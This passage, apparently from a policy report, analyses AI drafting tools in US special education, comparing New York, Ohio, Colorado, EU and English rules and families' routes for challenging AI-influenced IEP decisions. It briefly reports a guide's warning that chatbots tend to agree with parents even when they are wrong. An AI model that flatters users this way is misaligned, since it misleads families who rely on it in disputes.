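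Removing race from the inputs might not help much. In Example 5, software that assigns discipline risk scores never receives students' race, but it gives Black students higher scores. It was trained on the records of a school that punished them more harshly. The principal tells parents to trust the software because it doesn't have data on race. The IEP program could likewise reproduce the old pattern from earlier placements or disciplinary records. The school should stop using the recommendations and have teams recheck the plans it has already put into effect, starting with students it moved to separate classrooms.

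### Outlines instead of finished prose

The Foo Law Lab proposed bulleted outlines as one way to make IEP generators "enforceably require the heavy participation" of someone credentialed and trained to write IEPs.

Research on similar designs supports the idea. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested features that make users think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These features reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could discourage vendors who depend on renewals from using them.

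Outlines have two weaknesses. A hurried teacher can paste the bullets into another chatbot and get her polished paragraphs after all. An outline also sets the agenda, so a teacher who develops eight bullets may never think of the ninth. She could list the student's main needs herself before opening the tool, and the tool could give a source for each point:

> - Misreads long words (specialist's word list, September)
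> - Understands grade-level science when someone reads it aloud (science teacher, October)
> - Has trouble with transitions (no source found)

The teacher would delete the third line in seconds, but in a polished paragraph, it would read as smoothly as the rest. She would still need to open some of the sources, because a language model can cite a real report for a claim that isn't in it.

### New York City's ban and Ohio's permission

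The largest school district in the United States has tried to avoid the problem of review by keeping AI out of the task. In March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) listed "IEP or 504 accommodation development" among prohibited uses of AI. A stricter policy in September barred students from using generative AI through eighth grade. Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that, under this policy, staff still may not use AI to develop special education plans.

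The ban's scope is unclear. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the schools chancellor writes that qualified professionals develop all special education documents, and that staff may not use AI for placement and other decisions about students. Digital Government Hub's *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the March rule as a ban on "automated decisions" about plans. Suppose a teacher writes every goal herself and asks an approved tool to fix her grammar. She has made the decisions, so she complies with a ban on automated decisions, but a principal who reads the rule more broadly could discipline her. The city should clarify whether teachers may use AI this way, because they can't be expected to guess.

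Under a ban, a parent who asks whether AI wrote her son's plan can get a simple answer, and no child depends on a tired reviewer to catch something a chatbot made up. But teachers lose the kind of help with writing measurable goals that ChatGPT gave novices in Rakap's trials, and the city will struggle to detect violations, since pasted text looks like any other text. The ban also doesn't cover everything that matters to students with disabilities. Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reported that the city's approval process didn't evaluate bias or effectiveness, and the chancellor's note confirms that the process still covers only privacy and security. An approved tool may therefore be secure and still work badly for a student with a speech impairment.

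Ohio takes nearly the opposite approach. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce suggests using AI to write first drafts, combine staff members' descriptions of a child into one statement of present levels, develop annual goals, and generate ideas for instruction "with professional validation". It also tells districts to define which special education documents staff may use AI for, and to review each product's strengths and weaknesses. State law required districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but the department's special education page is guidance.

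The guidance doesn't explain what professional validation involves or how long it should take, so a district that follows it will have to work out for itself how to check the AI's results. For four of its suggestions, including using AI to identify evidence-based interventions, the guidance cites an article on the website of GoSolutions, a company that sells software to schools.

### Colorado's repeatedly changed law

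Colorado went beyond guidance by imposing legal duties on developers, but it has since weakened them. In 2024 it enacted the country's first comprehensive state AI law, then postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it before it had taken effect. The Georgetown lab had warned that IEP generators might not meet the 2024 law's risk assessment requirements, but the new law doesn't include those requirements.

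The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. That date still stood on November 20, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Enforcement could start later. In a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, the attorney general agreed not to pursue violations until two weeks after the court rules on a request to block the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general has also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise isn't binding.

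The law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including decisions about an "education opportunity". It doesn't mention IEPs, but it refers to student records procedures and district appeals, so legislators evidently expected it to apply to school districts. It excludes "classroom personalization" and tools that only summarize, translate or draft information for people to review in administrative work.

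Suppose Tessa lives in Colorado, and a product sold for writing IEPs recommends cutting her sessions from four to three. The team agrees, partly because of the recommendation. Colorado's law would probably apply, because the product did more than tidy the wording. Within 30 days, the district would have to give her parents a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it, which federal special education law doesn't expressly require. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would put a district in breach of this duty if it couldn't explain how the tool had influenced the decision, for example if the teacher could say only that the software had suggested the cut. These rules are an August draft that the department has since revised.

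The law could exclude a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. A company could therefore avoid the developer duties by putting that prohibition in its terms, which many teachers will never read. The exclusion might not protect the district, because it also depends on whether any "person" intended the chatbot for such a decision, and that includes teachers.

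Tessa's parents could also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, know enough about how the tool produced its output, and not default to that output. But the right applies only when someone requests review after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's best standard therefore doesn't cover the first draft, when review could prevent the harm. Districts can also use their existing records and appeals procedures if those give families a reasonable way to seek corrections and reconsideration.

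Developers of covered tools must tell schools the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, its known limits and the kinds of data behind it, and must provide instructions for monitoring and review. They must also give notice of updates likely to affect results. If a student sues for discrimination under state law, the court assigns the developer and the school each their share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the school used the tool as intended or marketed. Contract terms that make one side cover liability for the other's own discrimination are generally void. Using AI "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense" for breaking other laws.

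The replacement drops the 2024 law's requirements for risk management and impact assessments, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls burdensome. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the state removed important safety and testing requirements. For schools, the loss of testing matters more, because a developer that never looked for its tool's limits can truthfully disclose every limit it knows about and still disclose very few.

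### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps the testing that Colorado dropped. It treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding admissions or assigning people to schools | Software that ranks applicants to a special school |
| Evaluating learning, including to steer teaching | A program that scores Tessa's reading and chooses her next lesson |
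| Assessing what level of education someone should receive | A tool that recommends a separate classroom |
| Monitoring tests for cheating | Exam software that tracks eye movements |

Drafting an individual plan isn't on the act's high-risk list, so a tool's classification depends largely on what it does. The act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks, probably including tidying a teacher's prose. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate or predict things such as performance or behavior. A plan generator that uses a student's records to recommend a placement would probably count as high-risk.

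The act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the school. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document and test it, make it accessible to people with disabilities, and design it so that people can oversee it. Enabling oversight includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The school must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

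If staff set up a general chatbot to decide placements, and its maker never intended it for high-risk uses, the school may become a provider and take on duties that few schools could meet.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for education. But since February 2025, schools have not been allowed to use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An autistic pupil who wanted to wear emotion-recognition glasses in class would probably need the medical exception, because the glasses would infer her classmates' emotions.

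### AI-drafted plans in England

England has no equivalent of the EU's act. The education, health and care (EHC) plan is its counterpart to the IEP for children with greater needs. The local council, not the school, must collect advice from the parents, the school, an educational psychologist and others, write the plan, and make sure the child gets the special education in it. If a school's software fails, the family can still hold the council to the plan.

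Several councils have tried AI tools that turn professionals' reports into a draft plan. They have a strong reason to, since they issued fewer than half of new plans within the 20-week limit in 2024. No law specifically forbids using these tools, and the council is responsible for the plan whether or not it used AI. Data protection law restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, especially those based on health information. Under the Department for Education's guidance on generative AI, the person who produced a document and their organization remain responsible for it.

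A summary can easily weaken a plan. Suppose a psychologist recommends "three 30-minute sessions a week with a speech therapist", and the AI draft turns this into "regular speech and language support". This sounds sensible, but the family couldn't enforce it. In *L v. Clarke and Somerset* (1998), the High Court held that such provision should be specific and clear enough to leave no room for doubt about what the council has decided. Parents get at least 15 days to comment on a draft, and could usefully spend that time comparing every number in it with the original reports. The council should make the same comparison before it sends the draft, because many parents won't know to.

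### Is existing disability law enough?

People who think existing law is enough can point out that IDEA, Section 504 and the ADA already cover every failure in this section, whatever tool caused it. Parents can hold one party responsible, the district, which knows the child. New duties for developers could make it less clear who is responsible, and if a district and a vendor can each blame the other, a family may wait longer for the missing therapy. Small companies might also leave the market rather than pay for compliance, and some of them make communication software that few others would make.

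The case for developer duties rests on what a district can't find out. A district can check Tessa's draft against her file, but it can't see which data trained the model, may not hear about an update, and usually has too few students with any one disability to measure error rates. Even a large district with good lawyers would be duplicating, at great expense, the testing done by hundreds of other districts, when the vendor could test the product once. Existing law also handles one child at a time, so a ruling that Tessa's district owes her 20 hours of teaching doesn't make the vendor fix the fault for anyone else.

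The second case is stronger, as long as the new duties add to the district's without replacing any of them. A developer should have to test its product on the students it is meant for, publish the results and report serious faults to every customer. The family should still be able to get the services from the district without first proving whose fault the mistake was. The district and the vendor can argue later about how to divide the cost. If an update drops speech therapy from drafts in 300 districts, each district owes its own students the missing sessions, but the vendor should warn the districts because it has a list of its customers, while the first district to notice has no practical way of reaching the other 299.

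## Contesting a decision: who can challenge an AI-influenced outcome?

If a software update drops speech therapy from draft plans, some districts will make up the missing sessions as soon as a parent points out the mistake. Others will insist that the child no longer needs therapy, and the parent will have to challenge the decision. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can:

- find out that someone made it
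- see the reasons and evidence behind it
- argue against it
- take the argument to someone with the power to change it
- get a remedy if the decision was wrong

A family needs all five conditions to get a remedy. If each condition held for 80% of the families harmed by an error, and the conditions were independent, only about 33% of those families could get one. The conditions probably aren't independent, because a family with a good lawyer tends to meet all five, while a family that doesn't know its rights may meet none. The share would then be higher than 33%, but the same families would repeatedly go without a remedy.

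### A cut in Tessa's reading sessions

In an earlier example, Tessa read 84 words a minute in both September and January, but an update to a speech recognizer raised her score from 74 to 81. Suppose the district's planning software counts this as rapid progress and recommends cutting her weekly sessions with the reading specialist from four to three. The team adopts the cut over her mother's objection.

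| Condition | What Tessa's mother has | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Prior written notice, before the cut takes effect | Nobody at the school knows about the update, so the notice doesn't mention it |
| Seeing the basis | A description of the scores, and access to Tessa's records | Only the vendor knows how often the recognizer makes mistakes |
| Arguing | A right to take part in the meeting and bring evidence | She doesn't know that software can mishear a struggling reader |
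| A forum | A state investigator, a hearing officer or a judge | She can't afford a lawyer, or misses a deadline |
| A remedy | An order to restore the session and make up the ones Tessa missed | The district keeps using the software on other children |

Tessa's mother is fairly well placed to challenge the decision because the district is taking something away, which triggers a notice. Many AI errors leave things as they are, so they don't trigger one. If a screener never flags a boy, or a drafting tool never suggests a service he needs, the school doesn't have to send his parents anything. His parents can request the evaluation or service in writing, but they have to suspect a problem first. Once they ask, the district must either agree or send a notice explaining its refusal, which they can challenge.

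### Six routes and their deadlines

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Cost to the family | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent educational evaluation | Parents who disagree with the district's evaluation | No fixed federal limit | None, unless the district proves its own evaluation was appropriate | A second evaluation, which the team must consider |
| Mediation | Parents and the district, if both agree | None | None | A written agreement that a court can enforce |
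| State complaint | Any person or organization | One year | None | Make-up services, repayment, changes for other children |
| Due process hearing | Parents or the district | Two years, unless the state sets another limit | The hearing is free, but lawyers and experts are not | Make-up services, a new plan, private school tuition |
| Civil rights complaint | Anyone | 180 days | None | An agreement to change what the school does |
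| Lawsuit | The losing side in a hearing, or a student with a discrimination claim | 90 days to appeal a hearing, unless the state sets another limit; state limits usually apply to other claims | Court fees and usually a lawyer | Court orders and, under Section 504 or the ADA, sometimes damages |

States use their own names for some of these. The California Department of Education, for example, calls a state complaint a "state compliance complaint".

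**An independent evaluation** is a good way to challenge a doubtful AI score, because a qualified examiner from outside the district can listen to the child. When a parent asks for one at public expense, the district must pay or promptly request a hearing to defend its own evaluation. But weekly scores from an app probably don't count as an evaluation. In *D.S. v. Trumbull Board of Education* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a narrower assessment of a student's behavior did not entitle his parents to an independent evaluation at public expense. Tessa's mother may first need to ask the district to reevaluate Tessa.

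Parents can lose an independent evaluation if they don't first let the district finish its own. NASET describes *Richmond City School Board v. V.B.* (April 2026), in which a hearing officer ordered an independent evaluation of a kindergartner with serious behavior problems, although her parents had not made her available for the district to finish its evaluation. A federal judge reversed the order because the district had a right to do the evaluation itself. The parents had no lawyer and never responded to the district's appeal, despite several warnings from the court.

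In **mediation**, an impartial person helps the two sides agree. This could restore Tessa's fourth session within weeks. But the discussions are confidential, so other families whose children use the same software may never hear about the fault.

**A state complaint** is an underrated way to challenge an AI error that affects many children. The state education agency normally has 60 days to investigate and decide, and it can order the district to correct its practices for everyone. The complainant doesn't have to be a parent. In the withdrawn example about biased placement recommendations, the teacher whose principal ignored her could have filed one covering every student whose plan the program had influenced.

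**A due process hearing** is more like a trial. Both sides can call witnesses, cross-examine the other side's, and keep out evidence they did not see at least five business days before the hearing. It also offers "stay put" protection, which a state complaint does not. If Tessa's mother requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the district must generally keep providing four sessions until the dispute ends. The formal timetable allows 30 days to settle and 45 more for a decision, but extensions are common.

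**A civil rights complaint** alleges discrimination under Section 504 or the ADA and goes to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). **A lawsuit** usually comes last, because a family that wants a court to order the kind of help IDEA offers must normally go through a hearing first, even if it sues under another law.

The deadlines matter more when a fault takes time to discover. Suppose Tessa's cut begins on February 2, and her mother learns about the software update in November. Her 180 days to file a civil rights complaint ended on August 1, although the office can waive the limit for good cause. She has until the following February to file a state complaint. She has at least 14 months left to request a hearing, because the two-year limit runs from when she knew, or should have known, about the problem.

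Parents who use a voucher to enroll a child in a private school have fewer ways to contest a decision, and they generally can't request a hearing about the services the child gets there. *Understanding Dispute Resolution Rights and School Choice* (Reese, 2026), a webinar on making an informed choice, covers these differences.

### Burden of proof, experts and damages

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the side requesting a hearing, usually the parents, must prove its case, but left open whether state law can set a different rule. The burden of proof can change the outcome. A Maryland administrative judge first put the burden on Brian Schaffer's parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court told the judge to put it on the district instead, the judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. A few states, including New York and New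 Jersey, put the burden on the district by law.

Justice O'Connor recognized that districts have more information than parents, but thought IDEA made up for this. Parents can inspect records and get an independent evaluation, which gives them "an expert with the firepower to match the opposition." This reasoning works less well for AI. An outside psychologist can retest Tessa, but can't examine the recognizer's training data or measure its error rate for children with dyslexia.

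Tessa's mother may not need to prove why the software failed. If the school kept the September recording, the specialist can play it at the hearing and count 84 correct words instead of 74. She can then do the same with the January recording to show that Tessa's reading hasn't improved. This is much cheaper than hiring a computer scientist, and probably more persuasive to a hearing officer unfamiliar with speech recognition. If the recording is gone, the family has a harder case, and under *Schaffer* it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

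Parents who win can usually recover reasonable lawyers' fees under IDEA, but not experts' fees. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), a New York couple had won private school tuition for their son and asked for $29,350 to cover an educational consultant. The Supreme Court ruled against them because IDEA mentions attorneys' fees and did not give states, which accept federal money on the law's terms, clear notice that they might also owe experts' fees. The ADA's fee rule also covers litigation expenses, which the Justice Department interprets as including expert witnesses. A family that needs an expert on the software therefore has a financial reason to bring an ADA claim if the facts support one.

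IDEA can require a district to repay tuition or provide missed teaching, but it doesn't offer compensation for other losses, such as lower earnings. *Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023) made it easier to seek that compensation under other laws. Miguel Perez, who is deaf, attended school in Michigan from age 9 to 20. He alleged that his aides were unqualified or absent for hours at a time and that the school inflated his grades. His family expected him to graduate and learned only months before the ceremony that he would not get a diploma.

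Perez settled his IDEA complaint in exchange for extra schooling and then sued for damages under the ADA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead, holding that a student doesn't have to exhaust IDEA's procedures to seek a remedy that IDEA can't provide. He still had to prove his claim, and students generally have to show intent to get damages, as discussed under *A.J.T. v. Osseo*. The Court also ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that Section 504 doesn't allow damages for emotional distress.

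An AI tool could cause the problem Perez alleged without anyone intending it. If a reading app reported steady gains for a child who wasn't learning, her parents would see no reason to complain, perhaps for years.

### Who files and who wins

Critics of AI in schools often argue that students with disabilities are the least able to contest its mistakes. Evidence on disputes in general offers some support for this, although it predates most of these tools.

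The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared school districts in five states in 2019. In most of the five, families in very high-income districts used IDEA's dispute procedures at higher rates than families in very low-income ones. Parents and others told GAO that lawyers and experts were expensive, that taking time off work for a hearing was difficult, and that parents felt districts had more knowledge and money. GAO compared districts, so its results don't show the incomes of the families who filed. Districts with mostly minority students generally had higher dispute rates, so disputes weren't consistently less common in disadvantaged communities.

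Disputes are also more common for some disabilities than others. Perry Zirkel, a special education law professor, found in 2011 that children with autism accounted for nearly a third of a large sample of court decisions about FAPE and placement, about ten times their share of students in special education. This could reflect expensive services, organized parents or worse treatment by schools. Judges will probably see far more cases about an AI tool's mistakes with autistic students than with students who have, say, mild intellectual disabilities.

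Legal representation appears to make a large difference. Melanie Archer studied Illinois hearings from 1997 to 2002 and found that parents with a lawyer won about 50% of the time, while those without one won about 17% of the time. Some of that gap probably comes from lawyers choosing strong cases. But districts tend to settle the strongest cases before a hearing, which would make lawyers look less useful than they are. The true effect of hiring a lawyer is unknown, but these figures are discouraging for parents considering facing a district's lawyer alone.

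Much less is known about how language affects disputes, because federal counts don't record whether the parents speak English, and no national study appears to show how often parents with limited English file or win. The child's evaluation, the vendor's manual and most of the emails about the software will probably be in English, even if the parent gets notices in her own language.

### Students who cannot easily report a fault

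Most complaints about software start with the user. Leo, who speaks through a device he controls with his eyes, would have to use the faulty device to complain about it. If an update made the device's suggestions worse and he contributed less in class, his teacher could easily decide that he had lost interest. A six-year-old who doesn't know what her reading app is supposed to do would also have trouble complaining, as would a student with an intellectual disability who assumes that the computer must be right.

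IDEA relies mainly on parents to speak for these students, and the district must assign a surrogate to a child who has no parent available, such as some children in state care. Parents' rights can pass to the student at the age of majority, usually 18, with protections for those who can't give informed consent. But a parent isn't in the classroom, so although she may notice a fault in Leo's communication device at dinner, she could miss a fault in the captions on his history videos all year.

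Schools can check for such faults before anyone complains. Someone could ask Leo a few yes-or-no questions about his device each week using a paper letter board, and compare how much he says before and after every update. This takes minutes and would help him more than further written guidance on hearing rights.

### The reply that disabled students have more rights

On paper, students with disabilities have more ways to contest AI errors than other students do. If the same recognizer puts a classmate without a disability in the wrong reading group, the school doesn't have to notify her parents, explain the score, pay for a second opinion or attend a hearing. If the school suspends her over an AI flag, she has a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond, but that can be a short conversation. Students with IEPs can use all the routes in the table. Those with only a Section 504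 plan also have a right to a hearing and access to records, although the rules are much less detailed.

This strong reply rules out the broad version of the claim. Tessa has an involved mother and a specialist who counts words by hand, so she is better able to contest a wrong reading score than most of her classmates. But students with IEPs can also lose more from a wrong score. A classmate could spend a few weeks in the wrong reading group, while Tessa could lose a year of specialist teaching.

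The students least able to contest an AI error include those who can't describe it themselves and whose families lack money, time, English or legal help. They have the same rights as Tessa, but they depend much more on someone else noticing the problem.

### *K.W. v. Armstrong* and Idaho's budget formula

The best-known American case over a secret disability algorithm came from Idaho's Medicaid program, which used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The budgets paid for services such as help at home. In 2011 many of them fell sharply. The notices didn't explain why, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Several of the adults sued, and the case became a class action for about 4,000 people.

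The federal courts dealt with the notices first. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts until the state adequately explained them to the people affected. A person can't argue that her budget is wrong if she doesn't know whether the state miscounted her needs, changed its formula or made a typing error.

Disclosure of the formula then revealed that the state's developers had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because the data were incomplete or clearly wrong, and had built the formula on the rest. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The state had to fix it, test it regularly, and give people clearer notices and standards for appeals. It also had to make sure that people who couldn't manage an appeal had a suitable representative, which helps those who couldn't use a published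 formula on their own.

Parents can't simply take this ruling into a dispute over an IEP, for several reasons:

- It rested on the Constitution and Medicaid benefits, while IDEA has its own procedures. Courts are often reluctant to let parents bring constitutional claims that repeat their IDEA claims. According to NASET, a federal judge in Utah dismissed such claims in May 2026 in *Wilkes v. Canyons School District*, though the parents could revise them.
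- Idaho's formula set a dollar figure. An IEP team is supposed to decide for itself, so a district can say that the software only advised it.
- The formula was simple enough for an expert to check line by line. Nobody can do that with a large language model, even with full access to it.
- A ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts.

In a 2017 case about Houston teachers, a federal judge allowed a due process claim to proceed because the teachers had no way to check the secret software that scored their performance. Tessa's mother could make a similar argument under IDEA. If the district can't explain how the software reached its recommendation, she can ask the hearing officer to give the recommendation no weight and consider only the remaining evidence, which is a recording of Tessa reading 84 words.

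### Dismissed civil rights complaints

The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has been the main free route for families whose children face discrimination. Maria Town, the head of a disability organization, calls OCR an "accessible, low-barrier way" for students to enforce their rights without a lawyer (Diament, 2026, *Ed Department Dismissed 90% Of Civil Rights Complaints Alarming Disability Advocates*).

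A complaint to the Office for Civil Rights can work well. GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*, published in January 2026, describes an October 2024 complaint that a New Mexico district hadn't carried out a student's IEP or provided behavioral services. The office found that discrimination might have occurred, and by May 2025 the district had agreed to reassess the student's services.

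The rest of GAO's findings are less encouraging. They cover all kinds of discrimination from March 11 to September 23, 2025:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,269 |
| Investigations opened | 635 |
| Complaints resolved | 7,072 |
| Resolved by dismissal | 6,353 |
| Resolved in other ways | 719 |

The office dismissed about 90% of the complaints it *resolved*. Town's description of the department "dismissing 90% of 9,000 claims without even reviewing them" is wrong about both the number of claims and the lack of review. The 90% applies to about 7,000 complaints, some of which may have arrived before March. The office can dismiss a complaint during an investigation as well as before one, and it may also dismiss a complaint because the family withdrew it or another agency took it over.

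Dismissal rates were high before 2025 too. An earlier GAO report found that they ranged from 49% in the 2010-11 school year to 81% in 2019-20. The 2025 rate is higher than both, but the change from recent years is smaller than it appears from the headline. The figures aren't broken down by disability and don't measure how many of the dismissed complaints had merit.

Staff cuts overlapped with the dismissals. In March 2025 the department sent layoff notices to 299 of the office's roughly 575 employees and closed seven of its 12 regional offices. It put the 299 on paid leave while lawsuits continued. The leave had cost between $28.5 million and $38 million by mid-December. Officials then recalled those who remained and rescinded the layoffs in January 2026. GAO couldn't establish how many returned.

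The department's own figures don't support its claim that OCR had kept up with its workload without them. The office received about 2,200 more complaints than it resolved in those 28 weeks, and its caseload was growing by about 98 cases a week over the summer. A Michigan advocate with several hundred open complaints told Diament she had heard nothing since the previous March.

In January 2025, the office also stopped updating its public list of institutions under investigation, and it had not resumed a year later. A parent whose child's exam software failed couldn't use the list to find out whether families elsewhere had complained about the same product.

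### The plan to move special education and civil rights work

The June 2026 reorganization adds a second agency to each process. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will handle IDEA grants and give states technical assistance, while the Education Department keeps its legal responsibilities, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Strikes Deal To Offload Special Education* (2026). Families will still send civil rights complaints to the Education Department, but the Justice Department will investigate and resolve them.

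The administration argues that the transfer will improve enforcement and leave rights unchanged. In a letter to advocates and educators, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) promised "more formidable, responsive, and coordinated enforcement" from the partnership with the Justice Department, and said working with HHS would align services for people with disabilities. It also noted that IDEA and Section 504 predate the department, and that the president had asked Congress for over half a billion dollars more for special education.

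The agreement doesn't change parents' rights, because two agencies can't amend a statute by agreement, and parents request hearings and file state complaints without going through a federal agency. Whether enforcement will improve is harder to assess because there is little evidence yet. The Justice Department can sue schools, which could make some of them settle sooner. But its lawyers would have to learn what an IEP team does, and families would have another office to follow up with. Chad Rummel, who leads an association of special educators, objects that "IDEA is an education law — not a health law" and fears that HHS will treat students as patients.

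Whether the agreements are legal is unsettled. *Where Are Ed. Dept. Programs Moving?* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that agencies had not previously used such agreements to transfer entire programs. Researchers for Congress found no court rulings on how to interpret the laws the administration relies on, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked judges to decide.

Members of both parties in Congress have objected to the special education move. In July a Senate committee voted 13 to 9 for a bill to keep special education and several other offices in the department, according to Senator Susan Collins' office (*Senator Collins' Legislation to Block Transfer of Offices*). An amendment to protect OCR as well failed by one vote, K-12 Dive reported, so the bill would not stop the Justice Department from taking over civil rights cases. A House committee approved nearly all of the department's transfers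 that summer but left out the special education transfer, according to Disability Scoop's *Pushback On Ed Department Plan To Offload Special Education Intensifies* (2026). A department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the changes before they could show results, as quoted in Heckman's *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag* (2026).

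House members from both parties introduced their own bill in September to keep special education in the department (Arundel, 2026, *Bipartisan House bill aims to stop outsourcing of some Education Department offices*). Neither bill appears to have become law. For now, if the facts involve IDEA, a family with a complaint about an AI tool should probably file a state complaint alongside any federal one. The state's 60-day limit still applies no matter who runs the federal offices.

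### Parents who use AI in disputes

Parents can use AI too. A chatbot can explain an evaluation report at any hour without a lawyer's fee. It could help most with arguing a case, where families without money or experience are weakest. Special education complaints are rising, and some people in the field suspect that AI is a reason, but *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?* (Arundel, 2026) describes the evidence as "more anecdotal than empirical".

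*A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy in Special Education* (2026), from the Education Department-funded Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE), recommends using a chatbot to learn terms, organize concerns and prepare questions for a meeting. It warns that chatbots tend to agree with a parent even when she is wrong, and can push her toward a formal dispute too early. AI-written state complaints and hearing requests often leave out required information, which can lead to delays or dismissal. A hearing request, for example, must describe the problem, give the facts behind it and, as far as the parent can, propose a solution.

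Most of this is sensible, but the guide is misleading about deadlines. It says parents can file a state complaint or a hearing request "at any time", without mentioning the one-year and two-year limits. A parent who follows its advice to try a phone call, a letter and a meeting first should put the deadlines on her calendar before she starts.

CADRE tells parents not to paste their child's IEP or evaluations into a chatbot and to describe their concerns in general terms instead. This protects the child's privacy, but the chatbot then can't find the sentence in a 30-page report that contradicts the district's decision. A district with a properly vetted tool can search the whole file. States could narrow this gap by paying parent centers to offer their own secure tool, with someone on staff to check its answers.

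*Wilkes* shows what can happen when nobody checks AI-generated citations. A Utah boy with autism had lost his IEP when he started middle school and regained it at the end of sixth grade. His parents claimed that the district had denied him FAPE since third grade, and they appealed to federal court after losing their hearing. The district argued that claims about events more than two years before the hearing request were too old. The parents' side responded by citing cases that AI had invented.

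According to NASET, the judge ruled for the district on the older claims and, after a separate hearing, ordered the parents' attorney to pay the district $7,000 for legal expenses caused by the false citations. The family could still pursue its claims from the more recent period. Its argument about the earlier years may have been weak anyway, but the invented cases gave the court no real authority to support it. The attorney could have caught the false citations by looking up each case before filing.
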